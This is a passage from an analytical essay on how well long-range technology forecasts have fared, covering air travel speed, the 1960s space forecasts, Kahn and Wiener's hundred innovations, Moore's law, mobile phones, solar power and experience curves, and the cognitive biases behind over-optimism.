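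Adjusted for inflation, American domestic air fares also fell by nearly 60 per cent a mile between 1978 and 2019. Fares rose from about 8.5 cents a mile to about 14 cents, while consumer prices roughly quadrupled. Fees for baggage and other extras offset some of the saving. The risk of being killed on a flight also fell, from about one in 350,000 around 1970 to about one in 14 million around 2020.

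Passenger numbers rose by about 12 per cent a year from 1950 to 1970, while airliners were getting faster, and by less than 6 per cent a year from then until 2019. Jets also made flying cheaper in the 1960s by carrying more people and making more trips a day. So higher speed probably helped to start the boom in air travel, and the end of American fare regulation in 1978 helped to prolong it. But well over 90 per cent of the increase in passengers since 1950 came after 1970, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the plateau in speed would have been badly wrong to conclude that air travel would stagnate.

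### Light speed by 2060

Some people went on extrapolating the speed curve decades after it had flattened. In the early 2010s George Whitesides, then head of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic, showed a conference on interstellar travel a chart of the top speed of human vehicles by year. Speed had risen steadily for a couple of centuries and then stopped rising, but Whitesides noted that vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed. The Technium's *Plateau of Progress*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, reproduces the chart.

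That is close to 2057, the date given by the steady 12 per cent curve through the Wright brothers and Gagarin. But after a plateau of several decades, the curve would have to be steeper to meet that date. When Whitesides spoke, the record was still the one a probe had set in 1976, and speed would have had to grow from there by nearly 20 per cent a year for about 50 years.

Whitesides was describing what would happen if the trend resumed, so it would be unfair to count his chart as a failed forecast. He argued that the trend should resume because it would make interstellar travel feasible, but Kelly found obvious weaknesses in every method that speakers at the conference proposed for achieving it. There is also a physical limit, because an object with mass needs ever more energy as it approaches the speed of light and can never reach it. Kelly bet against light speed in this century, arguing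 that technologies based on energy generally improve much more slowly than those based on information.

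## How the space-age forecasts for the year 2000 turned out

Between 1964 and 1969, while NASA was preparing and then flying the Apollo missions, three American groups made detailed forecasts for the rest of the century. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, surveyed experts by questionnaire. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. A committee under Vice-President Spiro Agnew drew up timetables for sending people to Mars.

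All three expected much more human space travel than there has been. Kahn and Wiener's list is the most useful for testing the supposed pattern, because it also covers medicine, computers, weapons, farming and much else, and a panel of judges later scored all of it.

### The RAND survey of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes how RAND used the Delphi technique, which collects a group's opinion without a meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everybody's answers and then answer again, so nobody has to defer to a famous colleague or a good speaker. RAND approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of those 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, preventing war, and weapons. Each panel went through four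 rounds, about two months apart.

For most developments, the experts estimated the year by which there would be a 50 per cent chance of its having happened. Gordon and Helmer reported the median year and the range covering the middle half of the answers. Between rounds, they told the experts the majority view and the dissenters' reasons. The ranges typically shrank to about five-eighths of their original width.

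Going by their median dates, the panels expected a permanent moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984. By 2000 they expected a crewed Mars landing and passenger travel by rocket between places on earth. They also expected workers on the moon to be making rocket propellant by then, but some members objected that this would take at least 50 years, if it ever happened, because carrying the machinery there would cost too much. These members have been right so far. Gordon and Helmer showed their argument to the rest of the panel, but the median date was still 1990.

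The space experts agreed most closely about events less than 15 years away. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because people who have read the same schedule will give similar dates. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that a good forecast helps people distinguish genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The space panel did poorly by that standard, because the biggest genuine uncertainty was whether governments would keep paying.

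Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90 per cent confident an event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 per cent year. By that ratio, a moon base with an even chance of existing within 20 years would be 90 per cent likely within 36, or by 2000. A single miss at 90 per cent confidence doesn't discredit the forecasts, and the misses on the moon base, the fly-bys and the Mars landing aren't three independent errors, because all three projects depended on the same budgets.

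The population panel made the opposite mistake. It forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, deliberately fewer than a simple extrapolation would give, for reasons such as the spread of birth control. The actual population was about 6.1 billion. Continuing the growth rate of the early 1960s, roughly 2 per cent a year, would have given 6.4 billion, which was closer.

### A Mars landing in the 1980s

In September 1969, two months after Apollo 11 landed on the moon, Agnew's Space Task Group (1969) told President Nixon that the landing was only a beginning. According to Time's *The Price of Mars*, the group thought the United States could send people to Mars in the mid-1980s for not much more than the $24 billion that Apollo cost. It offered three timetables, the fastest of which had NASA opening a moon base in 1980 and sending the first expedition to Mars in 1983. The second moved these dates to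 1983 and 1986, and the third kept the 1983 moon base but set no date for Mars.

The table compares these dates with the RAND medians and with Kahn and Wiener's list, which has a single deadline of 2000.

| Event | RAND, 1964 | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Space Task Group, 1969 | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communication | 1968 | by 2000 | – | 1969 |
| Permanently occupied space station | – | by 2000 | 1976 or 1977 | November 2000 |
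| Permanent moon base | by 1984 | by 2000 | 1980 or 1983 | None; last landing in 1972 |
| People fly past Mars and Venus | by 1984 | – | – | No |
| Propellant made on the moon | 1990 | – | – | No |
| People reach Mars | by 2000 | by 2000 ("interplanetary travel") | 1983, 1986 or no date | No; robots landed from 1976 |
| Passenger rockets between places on earth | 2000 | – | – | No |

The RAND panel was almost exactly right about communication satellites, which are as much a product of the space age as moon bases. The forecasts that failed were the ones that required human travel beyond earth orbit or rockets cheap enough for ordinary passengers.

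NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966, and its budget was already falling when Agnew's group reported. The two timetables that set a date for Mars would have required the budget to roughly double. Nixon chose neither, and in 1972 he approved only the space shuttle. *Visions of Spaceflight* (2020) describes American planning for missions to the moon and beyond as almost dormant from the early 1970s until enthusiasts revived it at conferences in 1981 and 1984. When the *Augustine Report* (1990), by the Advisory Committee on the Future of the US Space Program, reviewed progress, only a dozen people had landed on the moon and only two robotic craft had landed on Mars.

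The 1969 timetables were proposals for what the country could do if it paid, and it didn't pay, so it would be unfair to score them as ordinary forecasts. The shuttle is a fairer test because NASA did get the money to build it. The Space Task Group wanted it by 1976 or 1977, and it first flew in 1981. In the early 1970s NASA planned for around 50 flights a year, which was supposed to make each one cheap. The shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, and launches never became cheap. The planners were too optimistic even about the part that went ahead, but we can't infer from this how late a fully funded Mars expedition would have been.

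The 1960s were also an unusual decade to extrapolate from. The first crewed moon landing came eight years after the first person orbited Earth because two governments were racing and one was willing to spend heavily to win. A forecaster needed some reason to expect that government to keep spending as heavily after the race ended.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn was a well-known nuclear strategist who turned to long-range forecasting in the mid-1960s. Time's *The Futurists* describes extrapolation as the basic tool of the new profession, alongside Kahn's method of writing scenarios that dramatise alternative futures. In 1967 he and Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which brought together five years of work at the Hudson Institute. The book lists the hundred innovations under a heading that describes them as "very likely" before the end of the century.

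Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities score the list independently. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reproduces their five-point scale:

1. Bingo: a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. Okay: a good prediction that came true.
3. Not yet: it might still happen.
4. Oops: just wrong.
5. What?: as in "What were they thinking?"

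Albright averaged the eight marks for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of the forecasts met that standard.

The cut-off is odd because it doesn't correspond to a majority vote. If six judges gave a forecast 2 and two gave it 3, the average would be 2.25 and the forecast would fail, although three-quarters of the judges thought it had come true. If four judges gave it 1 and four gave it 3, it would pass, although only half thought it had come true. The scale also mixes whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was, which could raise or lower the total.

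The best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. Human hibernation for months or years ranked last, and hibernation for hours or days ranked fourth from last. The two items between them were nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, which engineers had tried in Nevada, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

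Albright also divided the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight: aerospace, infrastructure and transportation, defence, materials, health and humans, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

The economist John Kay reached a similar verdict in *The future is not what it used to be*, after coming across a 1967 version of the predictions three decades later. He thought the forecasters had done surprisingly well in electronics, even mentioning two-way pocket phones, but that very little else they predicted had happened. There were no personal flying platforms or artificial moons to light cities, and people could not order their dreams in advance.

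### Did the leading technologies do worse?

Roughly 17 of the hundred items depend mainly on space, nuclear or transport technology. The table shows whether each had come true by 2000, with "partly" for forecasts that held only in part or are too vague to settle. Albright did not sort or mark the items this way, and no independent judge has checked the sorting or the marks.

| Technology | Came true | Partly | Failed |
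|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Satellite broadcasts to homes; worldwide mapping by high-altitude cameras | Permanent bases in orbit and on the moon, with interplanetary travel; spacecraft life-support methods used on earth | Reusable boosters for cheap launches; space defence systems; artificial moons |
| Nuclear | Widespread use of reactors for power | – | Nuclear explosives for mining and excavation; cheap elements heavier than uranium |
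| Transport | New kinds of cargo ship; cheap worldwide transport | New aircraft, including giant and supersonic jets; new uses of tunnels | New power sources for ground vehicles; individual flying platforms; cheap travel without roads |

Five of the 17 forecasts came true, four partly came true and eight failed. Some of these ratings are easy to dispute. Nuclear reactors supplied about one-sixth of the world's electricity in 2000, which seems enough to count as widespread, but Kay stressed that most power still came from fossil fuels.

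Comparing this group with the others requires an estimate, because Albright may have divided the fields differently from the way they are divided here. About 15 of the remaining items concern computers and communication. If 80 per cent of those were accurate, they account for 12 of the 45 successes.

| Group | Items | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, nuclear and transport | 17 | 5 | 29% |
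| Computers and communication | about 15 | about 12 | 80% |
| Everything else | about 68 | about 28 | 41% |

Space, nuclear and transport forecasts did much worse than forecasts about computers, but only a little worse than everything else. That small gap would reverse if Albright's judges passed just two of the four "partly" items, with the group's score rising to 41 per cent and the score for everything else falling to 38. Forecasts of hibernation and programmed dreams, which were not leading technologies of the 1960s, failed as thoroughly as those of flying platforms. Kay, too, thought that anyone who projected the historic pace of change in materials, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far too much.

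Computing was one of the most prominent technologies of 1967. RAND had given automation its own panel three years earlier, and almost everyone on that panel thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third of them expected social upheaval. If computers and communication are counted with space, nuclear power and transport as leading technologies of the time, about 17 of the 32 forecasts about leading technologies were accurate. That is 53 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for all other forecasts, so forecasts on this list did not fail more often when they concerned a leading technology. Watkins's predictions of 1900 gave a similar result for electricity.

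The more consistent division is between forecasts about handling information, which did better, and forecasts about moving or changing physical things. Watkins was right about electric communication and mostly wrong about electric ships and farming. Forecasters in the 1960s were right about satellites that relay signals and wrong about rockets that would carry settlers. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* provides a check from another period, using 81 predictions made in the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored them. Overall accuracy was high, and predictions about gathering and processing information did significantly better than those about physical effects. The scientists counted a technology as available once a tested prototype existed, even if no army had bought it in quantity. The gap therefore can't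 be explained simply by physical machines that worked but found too few buyers, as happened with the family aeroplane.

Some forecasts about computers were still badly wrong. RAND's automation panel gave 1990 as its median date for a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. Half of the final answers fell between 1984 and 2000, but no machine could do it by 2000. The panel also expected automatic translation to be in use worldwide by 1984. Most of the computing forecasts that Kahn and Wiener got right required only that computers store records, move money and carry messages for many more people. Albright attributes the success of such forecasts to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967.

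### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Muehlhauser, who was studying the record of long-range forecasting for a philanthropic foundation, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred would come true, 45 is a terrible score. In experiments, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of a general knowledge answer are usually right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

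Kahn and Wiener may instead have meant that 90 to 95 of the items each had a good chance of coming true, perhaps as low as 65 per cent. They would then have expected at least 58 successes, so 45 would still be too few, but the shortfall would be much smaller.

Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because of a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which Kahn and Wiener would have accepted even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That implies probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent, so he infers that they put every item on the main list above 83 per cent. The inference is clever but probably relies too heavily on a loose phrase. The items on the main list could have been more likely on the whole without each being more likely than every item on the second.

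The authors also denied that they were trying to predict anything in particular in their book. Muehlhauser notes this but points out that the book is full of statements that read most naturally as predictions. One example is a list headed "very likely".

Vague wording is a more serious problem, because it affects the score. Albright's judges largely agreed about satellite broadcasts to home receivers, whose existence is easy to check. They disagreed about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", examples of which could be found in almost any year since 1967. The judges also differed greatly in how many of the hundred innovations they thought had happened. Rantanen (2007), who used the list as a model for a hundred predictions of his own, counted only about 20 that had arrived by 2000, less than half of Albright's figure. Kahn and Wiener look even more overconfident on Rantanen's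 count, though a generous reading of the vague items would improve their score.

It is also hard to say whether 45 per cent was a good score for 1967. Nobody asked other experts at the time how likely the same hundred innovations were, so there is no way to separate the bold predictions from the obvious ones. Business use of computers, one of the best-rated items, was already spreading when the book came out. Wise judged different predictions, from 1890 to 1940, by a different standard, so his result, also under half, does not show that Kahn and Wiener were about average. The 14 per cent success rate that Fye and coworkers found for long-range forecasts is not comparable either, because they required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the stated year, while Kahn and Wiener only had to be right at some point in 33 years.

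## Computing and other cases where the extrapolation held

Albright credited the success of the 1967 computing forecasts to steady trends, the most famous of which Gordon Moore described in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Moore, the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian maker of silicon chips, predicted that the number of components on a chip would rise from about 50 in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. His forecast was as bold as many that failed, but it came very close.

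### Moore's five points

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, and the number of components on the line doubled every year. Each point was the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its packaging, but makes it more likely that a flaw will ruin the chip. In 1965 the number with the lowest cost per component was about 50, and the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) reports that laboratories could already fit about 60 on a chip.

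With so few data points, Moore could easily have got the rate slightly wrong, which would have made a large difference after ten years. His forecast of 65,000 is almost ten doublings from 64. The table shows what slower doubling would have produced from the same start.

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Components in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024-fold | 65,500 |
| 18 months | 102-fold | 6,500 |
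| 24 months | 32-fold | 2,000 |

The number of components doubled nine times in those ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*. That is about 500-fold growth, to about 33,000 components, so Moore's forecast was too high by a factor of two. If the doubling time had been 18 months, his forecast would have been ten times too high.

Gordon Moore gave reasons why the growth in components per chip could last, so his forecast was more than a bare extrapolation of the rate. Manufacturers could already make transistors on squares two thousandths of an inch wide. At that size, 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch, and the silicon discs in use were an inch or more across, so the components did not have to get any smaller. He knew of no physical law that forced some of them to be faulty. He argued that heat would not be a problem, because a flat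 chip has a cooling surface close to every part that gets hot. He also named components that would not shrink, such as large capacitors and inductors, which need volume to store energy.

Moore also had a commercial motive. According to the Computer History Museum, he originally made the forecast to interest customers in Fairchild's more complex chips.

### Transistor counts and clock speeds

In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. His earlier forecast of annual doubling had covered only ten years. If that rate had continued, a chip would have had about 69 billion components in 1995, when an Intel Pentium had nearly 5 million transistors.

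The slower rate held well. Starting from the 2,300 transistors of the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, a doubling every two years gives 77 billion in 2021. Apple's M1 Max, released that year, had 57 billion. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 had 208 billion, which is also close to the projection, but Nvidia had to join two pieces of silicon to reach that number. This is an easier test than Moore's original one, because it uses the biggest chips regardless of price, while he counted the components on the most economical chip.

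The Computer History Museum calls the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy because engineers worked to keep up with it. Having a shared target probably helped, since companies making chips, materials and factory equipment could plan for the same dates. But ambition alone can't explain the result, because the industry was just as keen to raise clock speed and failed.

A processor's clock sets how many steps it can take each second. Intel raised the clock speed of its processors from 66 million steps a second in 1993 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling it about every two years. At that rate, it would have reached about 3,900 billion by 2024. The fastest desktop processors that year reached about 6 billion, in short bursts.

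The cause was heat, which Moore had discussed in 1965. He wrote that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area, and for decades this was roughly right. But it depended on lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. By the mid-2000s engineers could not lower it much further, because too much current leaked through transistors even when they were switched off. Raising the clock speed then made chips hotter, so designers put several processors on each chip instead, which speeds up a program only if programmers can divide its work. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance: Game Over or Next Level?* (2011) reprints Moore's article as an appendix.

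A forecaster who extended the trend in transistor counts in 2000 would have been about right for twenty years, but doing the same with the clock speed of those chips would have given wrong forecasts within five.

### Mobile phones

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees that most technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* he lists some important exceptions. Mobile phones did better than even some of their inventors and promoters expected, as had computers, cars and railways before them. He thinks the main difficulty is guessing how people will want to use a new device.

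The usual example is a forecast that the consultancy McKinsey reportedly made for the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s, of about 900,000 American mobile phones by 2000. The actual number of subscriptions was about 109 million. People have retold the story so often that the details may be wrong, but a low forecast would have been understandable. Motorola's first hand-held phone cost about $4,000, weighed nearly two pounds and allowed about half an hour of talking, so few people would have wanted one. A forecaster who judged demand by the phones then available was assuming that the new technology would not improve, much as other forecasters assumed that its rivals would not.

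Extending the growth in subscriptions would have overestimated the total. American subscriptions rose from about 340,000 at the end of 1985 to 5.3 million at the end of 1990. Another ten years at the same growth rate would have produced almost 1.3 billion, more than four for every American. That is about 12 times too high, whereas the McKinsey figure was about 120 times too low. The extrapolation would have been the better forecast, but it needed an upper limit, and the size of the population was an obvious one.

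Odlyzko also gives a reason to be suspicious of takeover forecasts. The number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, even though both supporters and opponents of the railways had expected trains to replace them. People still needed horses to bring goods and passengers to the stations. He writes that communication and travel have also grown together, although people have predicted for about two centuries that better communication would reduce travel.

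### Solar power

Solar power is a useful comparison because it was not the leading technology of its time. Engineers first put it to practical use on a satellite in 1958, when atomic power was getting most of the attention. Farmer and Lafond report that in 1956 a solar cell that could produce one watt in full sunlight cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 the price was 82 cents.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated solar power. Lane's 1976 forecast of American solar electricity in 2000 was far too high, while the official outlooks of the 2000s and 2010s were far too low. For years the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed annual solar installations staying roughly level, but installations rose from about 17 GW in 2010 to about 50 GW in 2015 and more than 400 GW in 2023. The agency says its scenarios show what would follow from governments' policies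 and are not forecasts, but many people have read them as forecasts.

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, checked about 570 scenarios from 13 of the large computer models that climate scientists and governments use. The scenarios come from the database behind the latest full assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Several have less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has today. Solar power costs more in 85 per cent of the scenarios than in Baumgärtner and Farmer's central forecast, while the scenarios' wind power costs are close to their forecast.

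Much of the disagreement about solar came from old prices. Many scenarios start from a present-day cost that is too high, and correcting it brings most of them into line with Baumgärtner and Farmer's central forecast. The modellers' assumptions about future progress were therefore mostly reasonable, but they had not updated their figures as fast as the price fell.

It is too early to call the extrapolation of solar power a complete success. If solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, think that even the most ambitious scenarios from the IPCC and the International Energy Agency are too pessimistic. Their central estimate is that solar power will produce about 85,000 terawatt-hours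 in 2050, about as much as all the useful energy people consume today. But their 90 per cent range runs from 18,000 to 290,000, so they are confident that the official scenarios are too low, but not about any particular number.

### Wright's law

Energy researchers often forecast the cost of solar power from the amount that manufacturers have produced, rather than from the date. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed the rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles. The resulting curve is an experience curve:

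cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting output)^(−b)

The share saved with each doubling is 1 − 2^(−b). Suppose a unit costs $100 when manufacturers have made 1,000, and each doubling saves 20 per cent, so that b is about 0.32. A unit costs $80 when they have made 2,000 and $64 when they have made 4,000. After ten doublings, at about a million units, it costs $10.70. Cutting the cost by the same proportion again would take another ten doublings, bringing the total to about a billion units.

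Researchers also apply the term "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a fixed share each year. The two laws give the same forecast as long as output grows exponentially. If output in the example doubled every three years, costs would fall by about 7 per cent a year under either law. When growth in output slows, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, but Moore's law does not. For solar electricity in 2050, Baumgärtner and Farmer get a median of $8 per megawatt-hour from Moore's law, and $12 to $15 from Wright's law under plausible scenarios for output.

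Which of the laws is right matters a good deal to governments, because subsidies can speed up progress if making more panels makes them cheaper. But causation might also run the other way, with people buying more panels because they have become cheap. Baumgärtner and Farmer mention a study of the Second World War, when demand for weapons rose for reasons that had little to do with their price. The extra demand did lower costs, but a simple time trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law did.

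### How well the two laws predict costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas, including Wright's law and Moore's law, on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the later years and compared the forecasts with what happened, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law did best and Moore's law was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast badly, and Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

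Nagy and colleagues found that errors grew faster the further ahead the forecast. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the square root of the error rose by about 0.025 for each additional year of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

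They put the cost for large solar plants at about two-thirds of the household figure, which implies a central forecast of 4 cents in 2020 and a range of 2 to 8. New solar farms averaged nearly 6 cents worldwide that year, within the range but above the central forecast.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, which left 53. In their model, a technology's cost falls each year by its own average rate plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks add up over time. They estimated each rate from only the last five annual changes, then made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. In the basic version of the model, the expected squared error is proportional to

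t + t² ÷ m

where t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used. The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from misjudging the average rate. With m at 5, a typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times as large as one for the next year, on a logarithmic scale. The errors they found grew with time in roughly this way, but were larger, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next.

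Their forecast for solar panels has held up well so far. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year from 82 cents a watt in 2013, which gives 30 cents in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer's figure for 2023, converted to the same money, is about 23 cents.

These tests support trend extrapolation much better than a list of famous successes could, because the forecasters could not choose which years to count. The researchers still had to choose which technologies to include. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, which nobody could have done at the start. The technologies they removed included nuclear electricity, which had the weakest evidence of improvement of all 66. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of continuous production data, which excluded any invention that never found a market. About three-quarters of Farmer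 and Lafond's 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. The tests therefore provide much evidence on whether an established fall in cost will continue, but little on whether a new machine will ever become cheap.

Over longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than Farmer and Lafond forecast, although few technologies had long enough records to test this properly. The technologies that improved fastest also varied most from year to year, so even a good method makes larger errors about them. This could be one reason forecasts about the fastest-moving technology of the day are sometimes so wrong.

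Later work has not settled which law is better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. Lafond's chapter *Forecasting Technological Progress*, in a recent Santa Fe Institute book, reviews a decade of this research and ends with an agenda for more. After tests on about 60 technologies, Baumgärtner and Farmer still describe the choice of method as an open question.

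### Differences from travel speed and nuclear power

The successful extrapolations differ from those for travel speed and nuclear power in four notable ways. These differences are only suggestions, because anyone listing them already knows how the cases ended, and five cases are too few to test them.

| Case | Unit cost | Unit size and number | Physical limits | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fell about 40% a year per transistor | Tiny; made in billions | Far away in 1965 | Spread to new uses as prices fell |
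| Mobile phones | Fell | Small; made in billions | Not close | Grew until most people had one |
| Solar panels | Fell about 10% a year | Small; made in billions | Close for efficiency, distant for cost | Grew, at first with subsidies |
| Travel speed | Going faster cost more | Large vehicles, built in small numbers | Orbital speed, reached in 1961 | Few people would pay for more speed |
| Nuclear power | Rose two- or threefold in the US | Huge; built in hundreds | Not close | Slower growth than expected |

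A long record of falling cost was probably the best guide available at the time. Moore could see that components were getting cheaper, and expected their cost to fall by 90% between 1965 and 1970. Solar costs fell visibly for decades, but Baumgärtner and Farmer write that the few people who extrapolated the trend received little attention. Forecasters of nuclear power, by contrast, relied on expected rather than measured costs. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Forecasters could have noticed this long before the 1980s by checking earlier forecasts against the bills for finished plants.

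*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that the magazine MIT Technology Review made poor forecasts of breakthrough technologies, and similarly suggests watching for components that have improved rapidly over many years. This would have worked for chips and solar panels, but it would also have picked out clock speed in 2004, just as the trend stopped.

Forecasters could see the size of the units from the start, and Wright's law helps explain why it matters. People have built fewer than 700 nuclear power reactors, so the total has doubled only about six times since the tenth. Even if each doubling had cut costs by 20 per cent, the total reduction would have been about three-quarters. Solar capacity has doubled ten or eleven times since 2000 alone.

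Wind power falls in between. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4 per cent a year since 1980, but the average cost of installing turbines and connecting them has not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer think this is because manufacturers kept making turbines bigger and so harder to install, while solar panels stayed much the same size. If these trends continue, wind power will never cost less than about $35 per megawatt-hour. Small units do not guarantee success, however, as the family aeroplane failed even though it was also small enough to build in a factory by the thousand.

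Forecasters could partly see the physical limits in advance. The squares that Moore described were about 200,000 times as wide as the spacing between silicon atoms, so anyone in 1965 could have calculated that there was plenty of room to shrink them. Yet John Platt, a good scientist writing that year, thought the speed of light would soon hold computers back. Forecasters can also easily pick a limit that hardly matters. In 1961 physicists calculated that an ordinary solar cell could turn at most about a third of the sunlight's energy into electricity, and commercial panels have only about doubled in efficiency since then. Solar power became important because panels got cheaper, which the efficiency limit did not prevent. Nuclear power was not close to any physical limit, but the forecasts for it still failed.

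Demand was the hardest to foresee. Moore's article mentions home computers and personal portable communications equipment, but Odlyzko recalls that Ken Olsen, who helped create the minicomputer industry, doubted that anyone needed a computer at home. For years, solar panels were too expensive to compete with other sources of electricity without subsidies. Germany and other countries paid people to install them, and manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. A forecaster in 1990 could have extrapolated the falling price, but could hardly have known that governments would spend so much to keep it falling.

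## Why forecasters give the leading technology too much weight

The scored lists of 1900 and 1967 give little sign that forecasts about leading technologies fail more often than other forecasts. But some forecasts about leading technologies were far too high. In 1974 the IAEA expected about ten times as much nuclear capacity in 2000 as there turned out to be, and Stine expected people to travel at nearly infinite speed by 1982. Psychologists have found habits of judgement that could produce such errors, and there are also social and statistical explanations. Almost none of the evidence for these explanations comes from people forecasting technology decades ahead.

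### Ease of recall

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It leads to errors when something is easy to remember for another reason, such as fame.

In their best-known demonstration, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down every name they could remember. On average, they recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others.

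A forecaster in 1955 had read about atomic power for ten years and could easily think of new uses for it. If he judged likelihood by ease of recall, he would have rated those uses as more likely than improvements to coal-fired boilers, which seldom made the news. But people in the experiment were counting names they had just heard, and the question had a correct answer, so the result may not apply to forecasting.

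Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge a unique event by imagining a story that leads to it, and consider the event likely if the story comes easily. They expected these stories to be simple, with the most obvious thing changing and many others staying the same. This could explain why forecasters assume that rival technologies will stay the same, as Popular Mechanics did with cars and roads in 1951. The idea is plausible, but none of the ten studies in the paper tested it.

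Memory can also make forecasts too low. The paper cites research on people who managed flood-prone land and seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Similarly, forecasters may miss a technology that resembles nothing they have seen.

### The focusing illusion

Schkade and Kahneman's *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998) reports a survey of 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5, and others rated how satisfied a student like themselves would be at one of the other universities.

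After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, students' average satisfaction with their own lives differed by only about 0.01 points between the two regions. But students who were imagining someone else expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied, whichever region they lived in themselves.

They were right that Californians liked their weather better. Satisfaction with the winter weather was four points higher in California. But they were wrong to think that the weather would make much difference to life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which people who judge a whole thing while attending to one part of it give that part too much weight.

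Forecasts about fast travel often contain a similar mistake, because someone thinking about Concorde's speed could easily overlook the hours its passengers spent on the ground.

The way people ask for a forecast might encourage the illusion. In another study that the paper describes, researchers asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did. A mild hint had no such effect in the California survey, where researchers told half the students that the subject was climate. If this carries over to technology, seeing a few headlines about rockets may affect a forecast less than joining a panel on space, as some of RAND's experts did in 1964.

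The paper also cites a comparison over ten years, which is closer to the horizon of a long-range forecast. Loewenstein and Frederick asked one group how various changes would affect their well-being over the next decade, and another group how matching changes had affected them over the past decade. The first group expected larger effects than the second group reported. The study was about well-being, though, and the second group may have forgotten how much the changes had mattered at the time.

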